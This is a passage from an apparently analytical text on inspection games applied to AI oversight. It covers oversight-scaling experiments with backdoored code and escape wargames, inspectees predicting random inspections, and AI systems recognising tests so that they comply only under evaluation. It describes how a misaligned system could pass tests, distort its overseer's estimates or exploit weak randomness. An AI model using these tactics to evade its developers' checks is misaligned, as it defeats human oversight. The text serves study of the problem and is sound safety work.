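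Field evidence is harder to find. Most of the patrol systems US security agencies were using when Yang and colleagues wrote assumed a perfectly rational attacker, so using them did not test these models. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* that accurate behavioural models need a lot of data, which may not exist in areas such as wildlife protection.

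In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained a neural network on past games to predict the defender's payoff from its plan, without assuming a model of how the attacker reasons. They then searched for the plan with the highest predicted payoff. They report better results than earlier methods in 90 randomly generated network-security games, but the attackers were simulated, and each followed one fixed model of human error. The network also learned from 5,000 past examples per game, far more than most inspectors will have. Even so, its average error grew from at most 0.01 in games with four targets to at least 0.1 in games with 128, where individual payoffs ranged from −1 to 1.

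### When the mistakes do not come

Suppose the inspector in the two-site example plans for an inspectee with λ = 0.5, but the inspectee always makes its best choice. The inspectee then goes to B every time, finds it uninspected in 93% of rounds, and causes an expected harm of 4.65. The maximin strategy, which covers A two thirds of the time, limits the expected harm to 3.33 wherever the inspectee goes.

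| Inspector's plan | Cover at A | Harm if λ = 0.5 | Harm if the inspectee reasons exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against an exact reasoner | just over 50% | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Best against λ = 0.5 | 93% | 3.09 | 4.65 |
| Maximin | 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The fitted plan loses 0.24 less per round than maximin if the model is right, but 1.32 more if the inspectee reasons exactly. An inspector choosing between the two should take maximin if it thinks the probability of exact reasoning is above about 15%. The fitted plan does worse than maximin once λ passes 0.8, even though an inspectee at that level is far from exact and still goes to the heavily guarded site a third of the time. An estimate of λ from one AI model could easily be that far off for a more capable successor.

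The inspectee may also have reason to distort the estimate. An exact reasoner can gain by imitating a poor one, much as the poacher in Gan and colleagues' example gained by imitating someone with different payoffs. If the inspectee chooses honestly, the inspector covers A just over half the time and the inspectee gets 0.5 per round. If the inspectee always chooses as one with λ = 0.5 would, the inspector covers A 93% of the time, and the inspectee gets 0.59 per round even with its deliberate mistakes, then 0.93 when it stops pretending.

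Some methods limit how much the inspector can lose by misjudging the inspectee's reasoning. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2023), in *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game*, study a repeated game with two targets, in which the attacker sometimes makes its best response and otherwise attacks a favourite target out of habit. If the payoffs meet certain conditions, the defender can choose its moves so that the two sides' long-run average payoffs satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the attacker does. Suitable strategies of this kind do better than the plan designed for a perfect reasoner when the attacker acts mostly out of habit, and worse by a bounded amount when it nearly always makes its best response.

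### Assuming only a minimum of reasoning

The second allowance in Pita and colleagues' plan suggests a safer approach. The inspector can assume that the inspectee never gives up more than some amount ε of expected payoff, and plan for the choice within that limit that is worst for the inspector. This also covers an exact reasoner, who gives up nothing. In the two-site example with ε = 0.2, the inspector covers A just over 60% of the time, which makes B better for the inspectee by more than 0.2. Every inspectee within the limit then goes to B, and the harm is 3.0. A larger ε gives a weaker guarantee, and at ε = 1/3 the guarantee is no better than maximin's. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) analyses a general concept of this kind, which protects the leader against suboptimal responses and needs less knowledge of the follower's behaviour than earlier robust methods.

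Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Monotonic Maximin*, also do without ε. They assume only that the inspectee never picks a worse option more often than a better one, and they choose the plan with the best worst case under that assumption. Quantal response satisfies the assumption for every λ, and so does an exact reasoner who chooses evenly between equally good options.

In the two-site example this plan is the same as maximin, but it helps in Jiang and colleagues' example, where a defender with one guard protects three targets. The plan covers the targets 37%, 53% and 10% of the time and guarantees the defender a payoff of −3.65, compared with −4.38 for maximin. The best plan against a perfect reasoner leaves the attacker indifferent between the three targets and relies on it choosing the second, which gives the defender about 3.5. If the attacker spreads its attacks evenly instead,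 the defender gets −3.8.

The guarantee still depends on accurate payoffs, especially when the attacker reasons exactly. Under the 37–53–10 plan, the second and third targets are almost equally attractive to the attacker. If the attacker's gain from the third is slightly higher than the defender believes, an exact reasoner attacks it every time. The defender covers that target 10% of the time and gets −8.8, twice the loss under maximin. A careless attacker would barely react to such a small difference.

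Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who always chose the strategy that was worst for the defender among those their assumption allows. With six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs for the two sides, their plan gave the defender an average payoff of 0.37. A plan fitted to quantal response gave 0.10, and maximin and the plan for a perfect reasoner both gave about 0. In larger games with 12 targets, the quantal-response plan was expected to give 0.67 but gave 0.05, and the perfect-reasoner plan was expected to give 4.09 but gave −0.05. When Jiang and colleagues added errors to the attacker's payoffs, their plan stayed ahead while the errors were small but lost its clear advantage as they grew.

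The method is also slow, taking 446 seconds for ten targets. A cruder version, which assumes only that the attacker picks no option more often than its best one, took 0.19 seconds. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the plan is the same as maximin, so an inspector that treats the inspectee as purely hostile gains nothing by modelling its reasoning.

### Measuring the gap between AI overseers and the systems they oversee

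When the inspectee is an AI system, the inspector may be worse at reasoning as well as having less information. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by having language models of different strengths play games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from evading oversight.

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify and vote out one secret Mafia member (the Houdini), who eliminates a player every night. In Debate, two models (the Houdinis) argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it fails on one chosen input but still passes the original tests, and the Guard checks the code for hidden functions. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. Each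 side submits five actions per turn for five turns, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. Each model received one rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H, fitted so that the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time if the Houdini is 100 points ahead, and 9% if the Houdini is 400 points ahead. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once models play as well as the game allows.

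This shape was tested on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player wins by moving to 1 and then always to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once models could write a program that played this way, further ability did not improve their play. In a game like this, better reasoning gives an opponent no advantage over an overseer that knows the winning strategy.

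In Mafia, one of the four oversight games, the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings both rose with general ability, and the Guard's rose faster. In Debate and Wargames, the Guard's rating rose while the Houdini's stayed roughly flat. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because the Houdini's rating rose steeply and the Guard's hardly rose at all. The stronger Houdinis won by producing more backdoors that worked. The probability d that the Guard detected a working backdoor did not fall as the inspectee became more capable.

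Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers could help, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 100 points ahead in game rating, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of game rating. A single check then succeeds 36% of the time, a chain of two 200-point steps 41% of the time, and a chain of three equal steps 38% of the time. If the game does not favour the Guard, a single step is best.

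With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance of successful oversight across a general gap of 400 points was about 52% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A Debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 52% is barely better than chance. If 10% were the detection probability in the running example, it would be too low for deterrence, which requires an inspection to find at least one violation in five. Even constant inspection would leave a loss bound of 9 out of 10 on harm.

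These four figures are extrapolations. The strongest model in the experiments, a version of GPT-4o, scored 274 points above the weakest on Chatbot Arena, so no pair of players was 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the steps of a chain are independent. Engels and colleagues prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and a system that learned to deceive in training might do it better. In Wargames, a model's skill at describing an escape may not match its skill at carrying one out.

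Such games can show how quickly a weaker overseer falls behind against a known kind of attack, and which kinds of oversight fall behind most slowly. They are less informative about an inspectee that finds moves the designers left out. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini can change one Python program but cannot access the Guard or the scoring procedure. In Debate, the debaters always oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The judge's measured skill at weighing opposed arguments would then be a poor guide to its chance of finding the truth.

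## When the inspectee can predict the random inspections

An inspector that has judged the inspectee's payoffs and reasoning correctly can still fail to deter it if the inspectee can predict the outcome of the random draw that decides when inspections happen. Knowing only the inspection rate does not cause this problem, and the inspector's commitment depends on the inspectee knowing that rate.

In the running example, an inspectee that predicts every inspection complies on the quarter of days when it is inspected and violates on the rest. Its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.75 per day. The inspector loses 7.75 per day, the same as against an inspectee that violates every day. The loss bound still holds, but no inspection rate below 100% deters the inspectee on uninspected days, however high the penalty.

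The inspector also loses its evidence of violations. At an inspection rate of 25%, it catches a daily violator on about one day in four. An inspectee that knows the draws violates only on days without an inspection, so every inspection finds compliance. Unless the harm shows up some other way, an inspector that judges its policy by inspection results will conclude that the policy works, and may lower the rate.

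*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models the difference between knowing a player's probabilities and knowing the action drawn from them. In the model, a program plays a game on behalf of its owner, Bob. His opponent, Alice, can give up some of her payoff to analyse the program before she plays, which the paper calls simulating it. Mixed-strategy simulation shows her the program's probabilities, and pure-strategy simulation shows her the action it is about to take.

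In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Bob's program uses a random number generator to play each action with probability one third. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only these probabilities, which don't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she can win every time. Bob could instead pick at random among three programs, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. His overall probabilities are the same, but either kind of simulation reveals his move, because he randomises before Alice simulates the program.

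If an inspector draws all its inspection days on the first of the month and stores the list, an inspectee who finds the list can predict every inspection for the rest of the month. This is true even if the inspection rate is right and the draw was fair.

### A signal that is sometimes right

Often the inspectee has only a clue, such as a car in the parking lot or a pattern in past inspections. Suppose it receives a signal each day, "inspection" or "no inspection", which is right with probability a in either case. If the inspector inspects at rate q, the signal reads "no inspection" on a fraction a(1 − q) of days because there is none, and on a fraction (1 − a)q of days by mistake. After this signal, the chance of an inspection is

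(1 − a)q / ((1 − a)q + a(1 − q)).

The inspectee complies even then only if this chance is at least the deterrence threshold, written t here. Solving for q gives the rate the inspector needs:

q = ta / (ta + (1 − a)(1 − t)).

The signal multiplies the required odds of an inspection by a / (1 − a), where a is the probability that the signal is right. The 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4. A signal that is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%.

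| Signal is right | Rate needed to deter | Loss per round at that rate | Loss per round if the inspector stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 27% | 0.27 | 4.75 |
| 75% | 43% | 0.43 | 5.88 |
| 90% | 69% | 0.69 | 7.00 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.96 | 7.68 |

The announced rate of 25% is five percentage points above the threshold, but it stops deterring the inspectee once the signal is right more than 57% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. If the signal is right 99% of the time, deterrence requires almost constant inspection.

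To use the formula, the inspector must know a, which depends on how well the inspectee reads its surroundings. As with b and λ, an estimate of a for one AI system may be too low for its successor.

The formula also assumes that the signal is equally reliable every day. Suppose the inspectee learns the draw for certain on one day in five, at random, and learns nothing on the other days. If it guesses on the other days, it is right 60% of the time overall. But on days when it knows there is no inspection, no inspection rate below 100% deters it, including the 27% that the table gives for a 60% signal. At 27%, the harm is about 1.5 per round. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and an inspector should worry most about the rare days when the inspectee can be certain.

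### What one glimpse gives away

When an inspector covers several places at once, seeing whether one is covered can reveal which others are. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if the target is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The game is zero-sum.

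Without leaks, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each. The defender's expected payoff is then 0 whichever target the attacker strikes. Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard before striking.

The simplest way to achieve this coverage is to send the guards to targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, and to 3 and 4 together otherwise. An attacker that sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded and attacks one of them, so the defender loses 1. If there is no guard at target 1, the attacker strikes there and the defender loses 2. The defender's average payoff is −4/3.

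The defender can achieve the same coverage with all six possible pairs of targets, guarding 1 and 2 together with probability 10/27, 3 and 4 together with probability 1/27, and each of the other four pairs with probability 4/27. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 is then still unsure where the other guard is, and the defender's payoff is −8/9. Xu and colleagues prove that the best plan against this leak uses different coverage. One guard always stays at target 1, and the other goes to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker then learns nothing by watching target 1, and the defender's payoff is −1/3.

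| Plan | No leak | Attacker sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 0 | −1.33 |
| Same coverage, all six pairs | 0 | −0.89 |
| Target 1 always guarded | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The last plan protects the defender if someone is watching target 1, but the defender loses a third of a point if nobody is. It only works if the defender knows which target leaks.

Finding such plans is hard in general. Without leaks, the defender only needs the probability of guarding each target, and the best plan is easy to compute. If targets can leak, the defender also needs the probability that each pair of targets is guarded at the same time. Xu and colleagues prove that optimising over these pair probabilities is NP-hard, even if any guard can protect any target. The usual algorithms for large security games repeatedly solve a subproblem that is also NP-hard when targets can leak. The problem becomes manageable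 if only a few targets can leak, because the running time of Xu and colleagues' algorithm roughly doubles with each additional leaky target but grows slowly with the number of other targets.

A defender that does not know where the leak is can at least avoid obvious patterns. The standard way of turning coverage probabilities into deployments uses at most one more deployment than there are targets. With 20 targets and 10 guards, it uses at most 21 of the 184,756 possible deployments, so an attacker who glimpses one target can rule out many of those 21. Xu and colleagues propose two methods that keep the same coverage probabilities but spread the probability over far more deployments. One shuffles the order of the targets before each draw.

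### How people and language models give their choices away

An inspectee may be able to predict the inspections without seeing anything if the inspector randomizes badly. The standard test of how well people randomize is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose each side half the time. The incentives form the same cycle as in the basic inspection game.

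People who try to be random tend to switch too often. Suppose someone inspects on 25% of days overall but never two days in a row. The inspectee can safely violate on the day after each inspection. On all other days the inspection rate is 33%, which still deters it. The inspectee therefore violates on one day in four, causing an average harm of 2.5 per day, and the inspector never catches it.

In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine that exploited such habits. It played matching pennies against people and recorded what they did after particular sequences of wins, losses and switches. If a player had done the same thing twice in the same situation, the machine bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, notes that in laboratory games of this kind, a group's choices often come close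 to equilibrium while individuals depart from it. Professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to equilibrium.

An AI inspector may be worse than a person at randomizing. Foster asked six language models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, in a task with no opponent. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers. A model that always chose the more likely option would never inspect if it were told to inspect a quarter of the time.

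When the models were shown their earlier choices, they tended to fill quotas. With a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance. If inspections followed such a quota, an inspectee that counted them would know when no more were coming in that sequence.

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for a particular outcome rises. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each side half the time, just as a higher penalty leaves the violation rate unchanged in the inspection game. At the highest prize, the models chose the side with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of answers, as did 96% of people in the original experiment. An inspector with the same habit would inspect more where its own losses are larger, and the inspectee could commit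 violations elsewhere. In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action anyway. In one, Gemma 4 wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin.

Other studies had similar results. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), large models such as GPT and Gemini were at least as biased and deterministic as smaller ones when asked for random numbers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models are less random after they are trained to follow instructions, and links this to weakness in games that require unpredictable play.

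The bias also changes with the setting. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when the instructions were in English, but its choices collapsed completely in Chinese. Most models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives, but most did much better at producing random four-digit PINs. A model that passes a test of randomness in one setting may therefore fail in another.

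Access to a random number generator lowered the average error in Foster's task with stated probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would produce. But in the game, the models could choose whether to use it, and Gemma 4 did so in only 7% of its decisions when the prizes were unequal. Four of the six models were still exploitable, and an opponent that had seen half of their answers could gain 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against the other half.

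Foster adds that an opponent could learn a model's habits from one copy and use them against another. An inspectee with access to the same model might therefore practice in private against a copy of its inspector. This is a good reason to let ordinary software make the random draw, and not to let the model decide whether to follow it.

### Running out of randomness

Software can also be predictable if it has too few random bits, or coin flips. In the game studied in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011), the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. The equilibrium over n rounds requires n flips. If a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) flips, its opponent can win at least γ per round on average. With 50 flips for 100 rounds, the opponent can win an average of 0.5 per round, which means guessing right 75% of the time.

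The opponent can win by listing every sequence of moves that the limited player could produce, crossing out those that do not fit its moves so far, and betting on the most common next move among those that remain. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining sequences.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends this to every repeated zero-sum game, and to any game in which each player's equilibrium payoff is no higher than the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. The running example is such a game when neither side commits to an announced strategy, with payoffs of −1 for the inspector and 0 for the inspectee. The randomness the inspector needs in that case therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

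Listing all possible sequences quickly becomes impractical, and cryptography relies on this. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can tell from a truly random one. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern cryptography depends on them. Budinich and Fortnow show that if one-way functions exist, a short seed is enough for a near-equilibrium between players with limited computing time. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they do not exist, an opponent with limited computing time can exploit a player with too little randomness in any repeated zero-sum game.

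A good generator with a secret seed should thus protect the inspector even from an inspectee that reasons much better. But the inspectee might steal the seed, or the inspector might choose a weak generator. Many programming languages have default generators built for speed, and someone who collects enough of their output can work out the rest. Budinich and Fortnow also describe generators that need even shorter seeds but only fool opponents up to a fixed amount of computing time, so an inspector using one would be relying on the inspectee not exceeding that limit.

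Related research measures how much more complex a player must be than its opponent to outguess it. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), Ben-Porath represents each player by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Players choose their automata at random, and the automata then play each other forever.

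Ben-Porath proves that in a zero-sum game, when n is large, an opponent whose number of states is any polynomial of n, say n² or n¹⁰, gains almost nothing against a player with n states. The smaller player can defend itself by drawing n moves with the equilibrium probabilities and repeating them forever. An opponent with more than about e^(cn ln n) states, where c is a constant, can predict the smaller player's moves and hold it to the payoff it would get if it had to announce each move.

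Later work lowered the number of states needed. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) shows that about 2^n are enough in odds and evens, another name for matching pennies. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) finds that an opponent with 1.999^n states already predicts nearly every move, so prediction does not begin abruptly at 2^n.

An exponentially larger opponent is feasible, because a machine with 2^n states needs only n bits of memory. If an inspector draws a random schedule for 1,000 days and then repeats it, an inspectee can store the schedule in 1,000 bits and predict every inspection after the first cycle. The theorem's averages run over infinitely many rounds, so the years spent learning the schedule do not affect them. The inspector can avoid the problem by never reusing a sequence.

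### Drawing after the act

If the inspector draws only after the inspectee has filed its accounts or submitted its code, the inspectee can have no clue about the result, and the required rate returns to 20%. The draw should come from a physical source, such as dice or electronic noise, because a pseudorandom generator's output is fixed as soon as someone chooses the seed. If both sides watch the draw, the inspectee can also check that the inspector keeps to its announced rate. The inspectee must not be able to tamper with the source, because even a fair coin does not protect against a player with moves the inspector has not considered, such as the quantum moves in a well-known coin game.

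This remedy relies on the act being reversible, as the basic game assumes. If the draw comes after the harm, the inspector loses 10 from every violation whether or not an inspection finds it, so the bound on its loss from harm is 10 even with constant inspection. Deterrence can still work, but if the inspectee keeps its gain of 1 when caught and receives a penalty of 4, violating has an expected payoff of 1 − 4q and the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. No inspection rate deters an inspectee that can put itself beyond punishment before the draw.

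A bank can hold a transfer, and a developer can keep an AI system's code from running, until the random draw has taken place and the inspector has checked whatever it selected. This delays every act, including the harmless ones, and it isn't possible for an act that takes effect at once, such as revealing a secret.

Random inspections also deter less if the inspectee can see how many remain, because it can wait until they are used up before violating, as in the three-period game. If the inspector makes exactly one inspection per five-day week, on a day chosen at random, the average inspection rate is 20%, but the inspectee can violate safely on the days after the inspection. There are two such days a week on average, and the harm averages 4 per day.

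The inspector can avoid this by making a separate random draw each day, with a chance of inspection just over 20%, so that the inspectee can't use one day's outcome to predict the next. But the number of inspections then varies from week to week. At 20%, about a third of weeks have no inspection and about 6% have three or more. The inspector needs enough staff for the busy weeks, and an inspectee that knows there are only two inspectors can work out when both are occupied.

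Knowing where the inspectors are helps an inspectee less if a violation takes time. Xu and colleagues point out that in research on patrols, an attacker may see exactly where the guard is and still fail, because the guard returns before the attack is complete. The defender then has to keep the gaps between visits shorter than the time an attack takes. If violations last long enough, a regular, predictable schedule can be enough.

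### When the inspector can predict the inspectee

Prediction can also help the inspector. If the inspectee is a program, the inspector may be able to run a copy and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's action in advance. Only the player who simulates benefits in zero-sum games, but both can benefit where the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

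In their example, Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company share a $50,000 profit. If it defects, it steals everything. Without simulation, she refuses. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company instructs it to steal with 7% probability, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Cheaper simulation makes the company less likely to instruct theft (1% if simulation costs $1,000), but does not make Alice simulate more often.

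The running example without commitment works the same way. Suppose the inspector can simulate the inspectee for 0.1 and inspects only if the simulated copy violates. In equilibrium it simulates 20% of the time, the same rate at which it previously inspected, but the violation rate falls from 10% to about 1.1% and the inspector's loss falls from 1 to 0.11 per round. That is less than the 0.25 it loses by announcing an inspection rate of 25%.

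Simulation no longer benefits the inspector if the inspectee has randomness that the inspector cannot predict. If the inspectee uses a private random draw to violate 9% of the time, simulation reveals that probability but not the draw. The inspector's expected loss from a violation is 9% of 10, or 0.9, which is less than the inspection cost of 1, so it does not inspect and gains nothing for the cost of the simulation.

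Kovařík and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for a similar trust game, in which Alice decides whether to trust a program sent by Bob. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals. Bob can send a program that steals about one time in six, so that trusting it only just breaks even. Alice then cannot recover the cost of simulating it, so she refuses to deal with him. They prove that learning only the probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before responding, as long as the simulated player never picks a response that both sides could improve on.

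Simulation can help again if Alice has an option between full trust and none. Suppose she can expose less of her money, gaining $10,000 if the program cooperates and losing $25,000 if it steals. Bob's program must then cooperate about 88% of the time to keep her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to pay for simulation if it is cheap. Similarly, the inspector of an AI system could grant limited access when a simulation suggests moderate risk, rather than choosing between full access and a shutdown.

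An AI system may find it hard to randomize privately. The developer usually runs the model and supplies the random numbers that determine its output, so it can in principle reuse them to simulate the model, although small differences in hardware can change the result. Models' habits also make them easier to predict. When Foster raised the prize for one side, Gemma 4 chose that side in all 40 answers for 65 of the 72 versions of the question. A system with its own random number tool, or with inputs the inspector cannot reproduce, would be harder to predict.

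Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume throughout that the AI system cannot tell when it is in a simulation, or at least cannot act on that knowledge. A system that can do both could comply in every simulation and violate in the real case. The inspector would then spend resources on simulations that gave false reassurance.

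## When an AI system can tell a test from real use

Developers test an AI system before they release it, and hold it back if it misbehaves. This is an inspection game in which the tests are the inspections and real use is the uninspected time. In the games so far, an inspected day looked like any other, so the inspectee had to guess when inspections would happen. But a test can look different from real use, for example because it resembles an exam or because its simulated tools return odd results. A system with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, can then detect an inspection however well the developer randomised.

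The penalty differs too. A system that fails pays no fine and loses only the chance to act in real use.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse several versions of this game in which the AI system is either aligned, and aims to comply, or misaligned, with aims that conflict with the developer's. They note that the argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or have desires. It only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it lowered emissions during tests.

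### 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses

A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and plans to use it on 10,000 real tasks afterward. On each test or task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or violates by writing code with a security hole. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and it releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no violation. For now, we assume that the company spots every violation in a test.

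A clean test record is strong evidence against misalignment only if a misaligned assistant would probably have violated during the tests. If such an assistant violates on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances, it gets through 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 tries, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But the 1% is a guess. At a rate of 0.01%, a misaligned assistant passes 90% of the time and a clean record is weak evidence. The rate also wouldn't be fixed for a strategic assistant, which would choose it with the tests in mind.

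If a misaligned assistant recognises every test, it complies in all 1,000 tests and then violates up to 10,000 times in real use. An aligned assistant would have the same clean test record, so the company still has to put the chance of misalignment at 50%, and more tests would not change that. The tests can still show that the assistant can do certain tasks, since it cannot solve them by pretending.

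The opposite extreme is a set of tests that the assistant cannot tell from real use at all. It must then violate with the same probability p everywhere. Let its payoff be 0 if the company does not release it, 1 for each violation in real use and u for each use in which it complies. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u].

The first factor is the chance of passing. If u = 0, the assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then passes 37% of the time and, when it does, produces 10 insecure programs on average. With ten times as many tests, the assistant would be no less likely to pass, but it would violate a tenth as often.

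The value of u matters a great deal, and the company cannot observe it.

| Value of a compliant use to the assistant | Violates on | Passes | Average violations if released | Average violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no tasks | always | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1% of tasks | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% of tasks | 1 time in 57,000 | 109 | 0.002 |

An assistant that gains slightly from compliant use behaves perfectly so that it stays in use. An assistant that loses slightly from compliant use has little reason to hold back, and the tests catch it. The middle row is the worst case for the company because an assistant with u = 0 maximises the number of violations that get through. So 3.7 is an upper bound on the company's loss whatever the assistant's payoffs are, as long as the assistant cannot tell tests from real use and the company spots every violation in a test.

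### When only some situations give themselves away

Most tests probably fall between these extremes. Kovařík and colleagues take an intermediate version from Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. On each task, the system either sees a sign that settles whether it is in a test or sees nothing useful. With a sign, its choice is easy. Without one, the best choice depends on where signs tend to appear. Chen and colleagues' formula gives these results for the coding assistant with u = 0:

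| Where a certain sign appears | Passes | Average violations if released | Average violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| In half of the tests | 37% | 20 | 7.4 |
| In 90% of the tests | 37% | 100 | 37 |
| In 1% of real uses | always | 100 | 100 |
| In 10% of real uses | always | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A test is wasted if it contains a sign that lets the assistant recognise it as a test. If the assistant recognises 900 out of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 are useful, but the company can make up for the loss by running more.

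Signs that appear in real use do more damage than signs that appear in tests, because the assistant can violate only when it is certain that it is in real use and comply otherwise. It then passes every test, however many there are. This is its best plan even if only one real use in 1,000 contains a sign that makes it certain. Similarly, in the previous section's result about inspection days, rare moments of certainty mattered more than average accuracy.

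The last version drops the assumption that the company spots every violation. Kovařík and colleagues give the assistant a third option, "pretend", which means doing whatever serves its aims best among the actions the evaluator cannot tell from compliance. A misaligned assistant therefore never complies, since pretending serves its aims better and is equally safe from detection.

The formula for indistinguishable tests still applies if u stands for the value of pretending. If pretending is worth 0.1, the assistant pretends on every task and passes every time, even though it cannot recognise any of the tests. The detection probability d for this option is zero, and the bound of 3.7 covers only the violations the company can see.

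### What a lack of memory can prove

Chen and colleagues ask how much a developer can achieve when the system does not know whether it is in a test. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the system doesn't remember earlier events that would tell it where it is. People can rarely be made to forget, but a developer can run many copies of an AI system from the same starting state.

In the model, the developer gains G if the released system complies and loses 1 if it violates. A misaligned system gains R if it violates in real use and loses 1 if it complies there. Both get 0 if the developer doesn't release the system. The developer chooses a number of tests and a rule for when to release.

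Suppose R = 4 and G = 0.2. The system is willing to comply up to 80% of the time in real use, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. The developer wants to release the system only if it expects compliance at least 83% of the time. No misaligned system will comply that often, so the developer's best plan is to screen it out by demanding a perfect record. With ten tests, the system complies on 73% of tasks and passes 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing falls with every extra test and approaches zero.

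If G = 1, the developer gains from releasing any system that complies more than half the time. It can then do better than screening by using what Chen and colleagues call disciplining. It announces that it will release the system if the share of compliant test answers reaches a threshold slightly below 80%. With many tests, a misaligned system complies at about that rate in the tests, and in real use too, because it can't tell the two apart. The developer gains about 0.6 from releasing it.

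Disciplining depends on commitment, as deterrence does in the basic inspection game. A developer that knew a misaligned system was worth releasing would release it whatever the tests showed, and a system that foresaw this would stop complying. Screening doesn't depend on commitment. Without commitment, the developer can do as well as if it could identify and reject misaligned systems, but no better.

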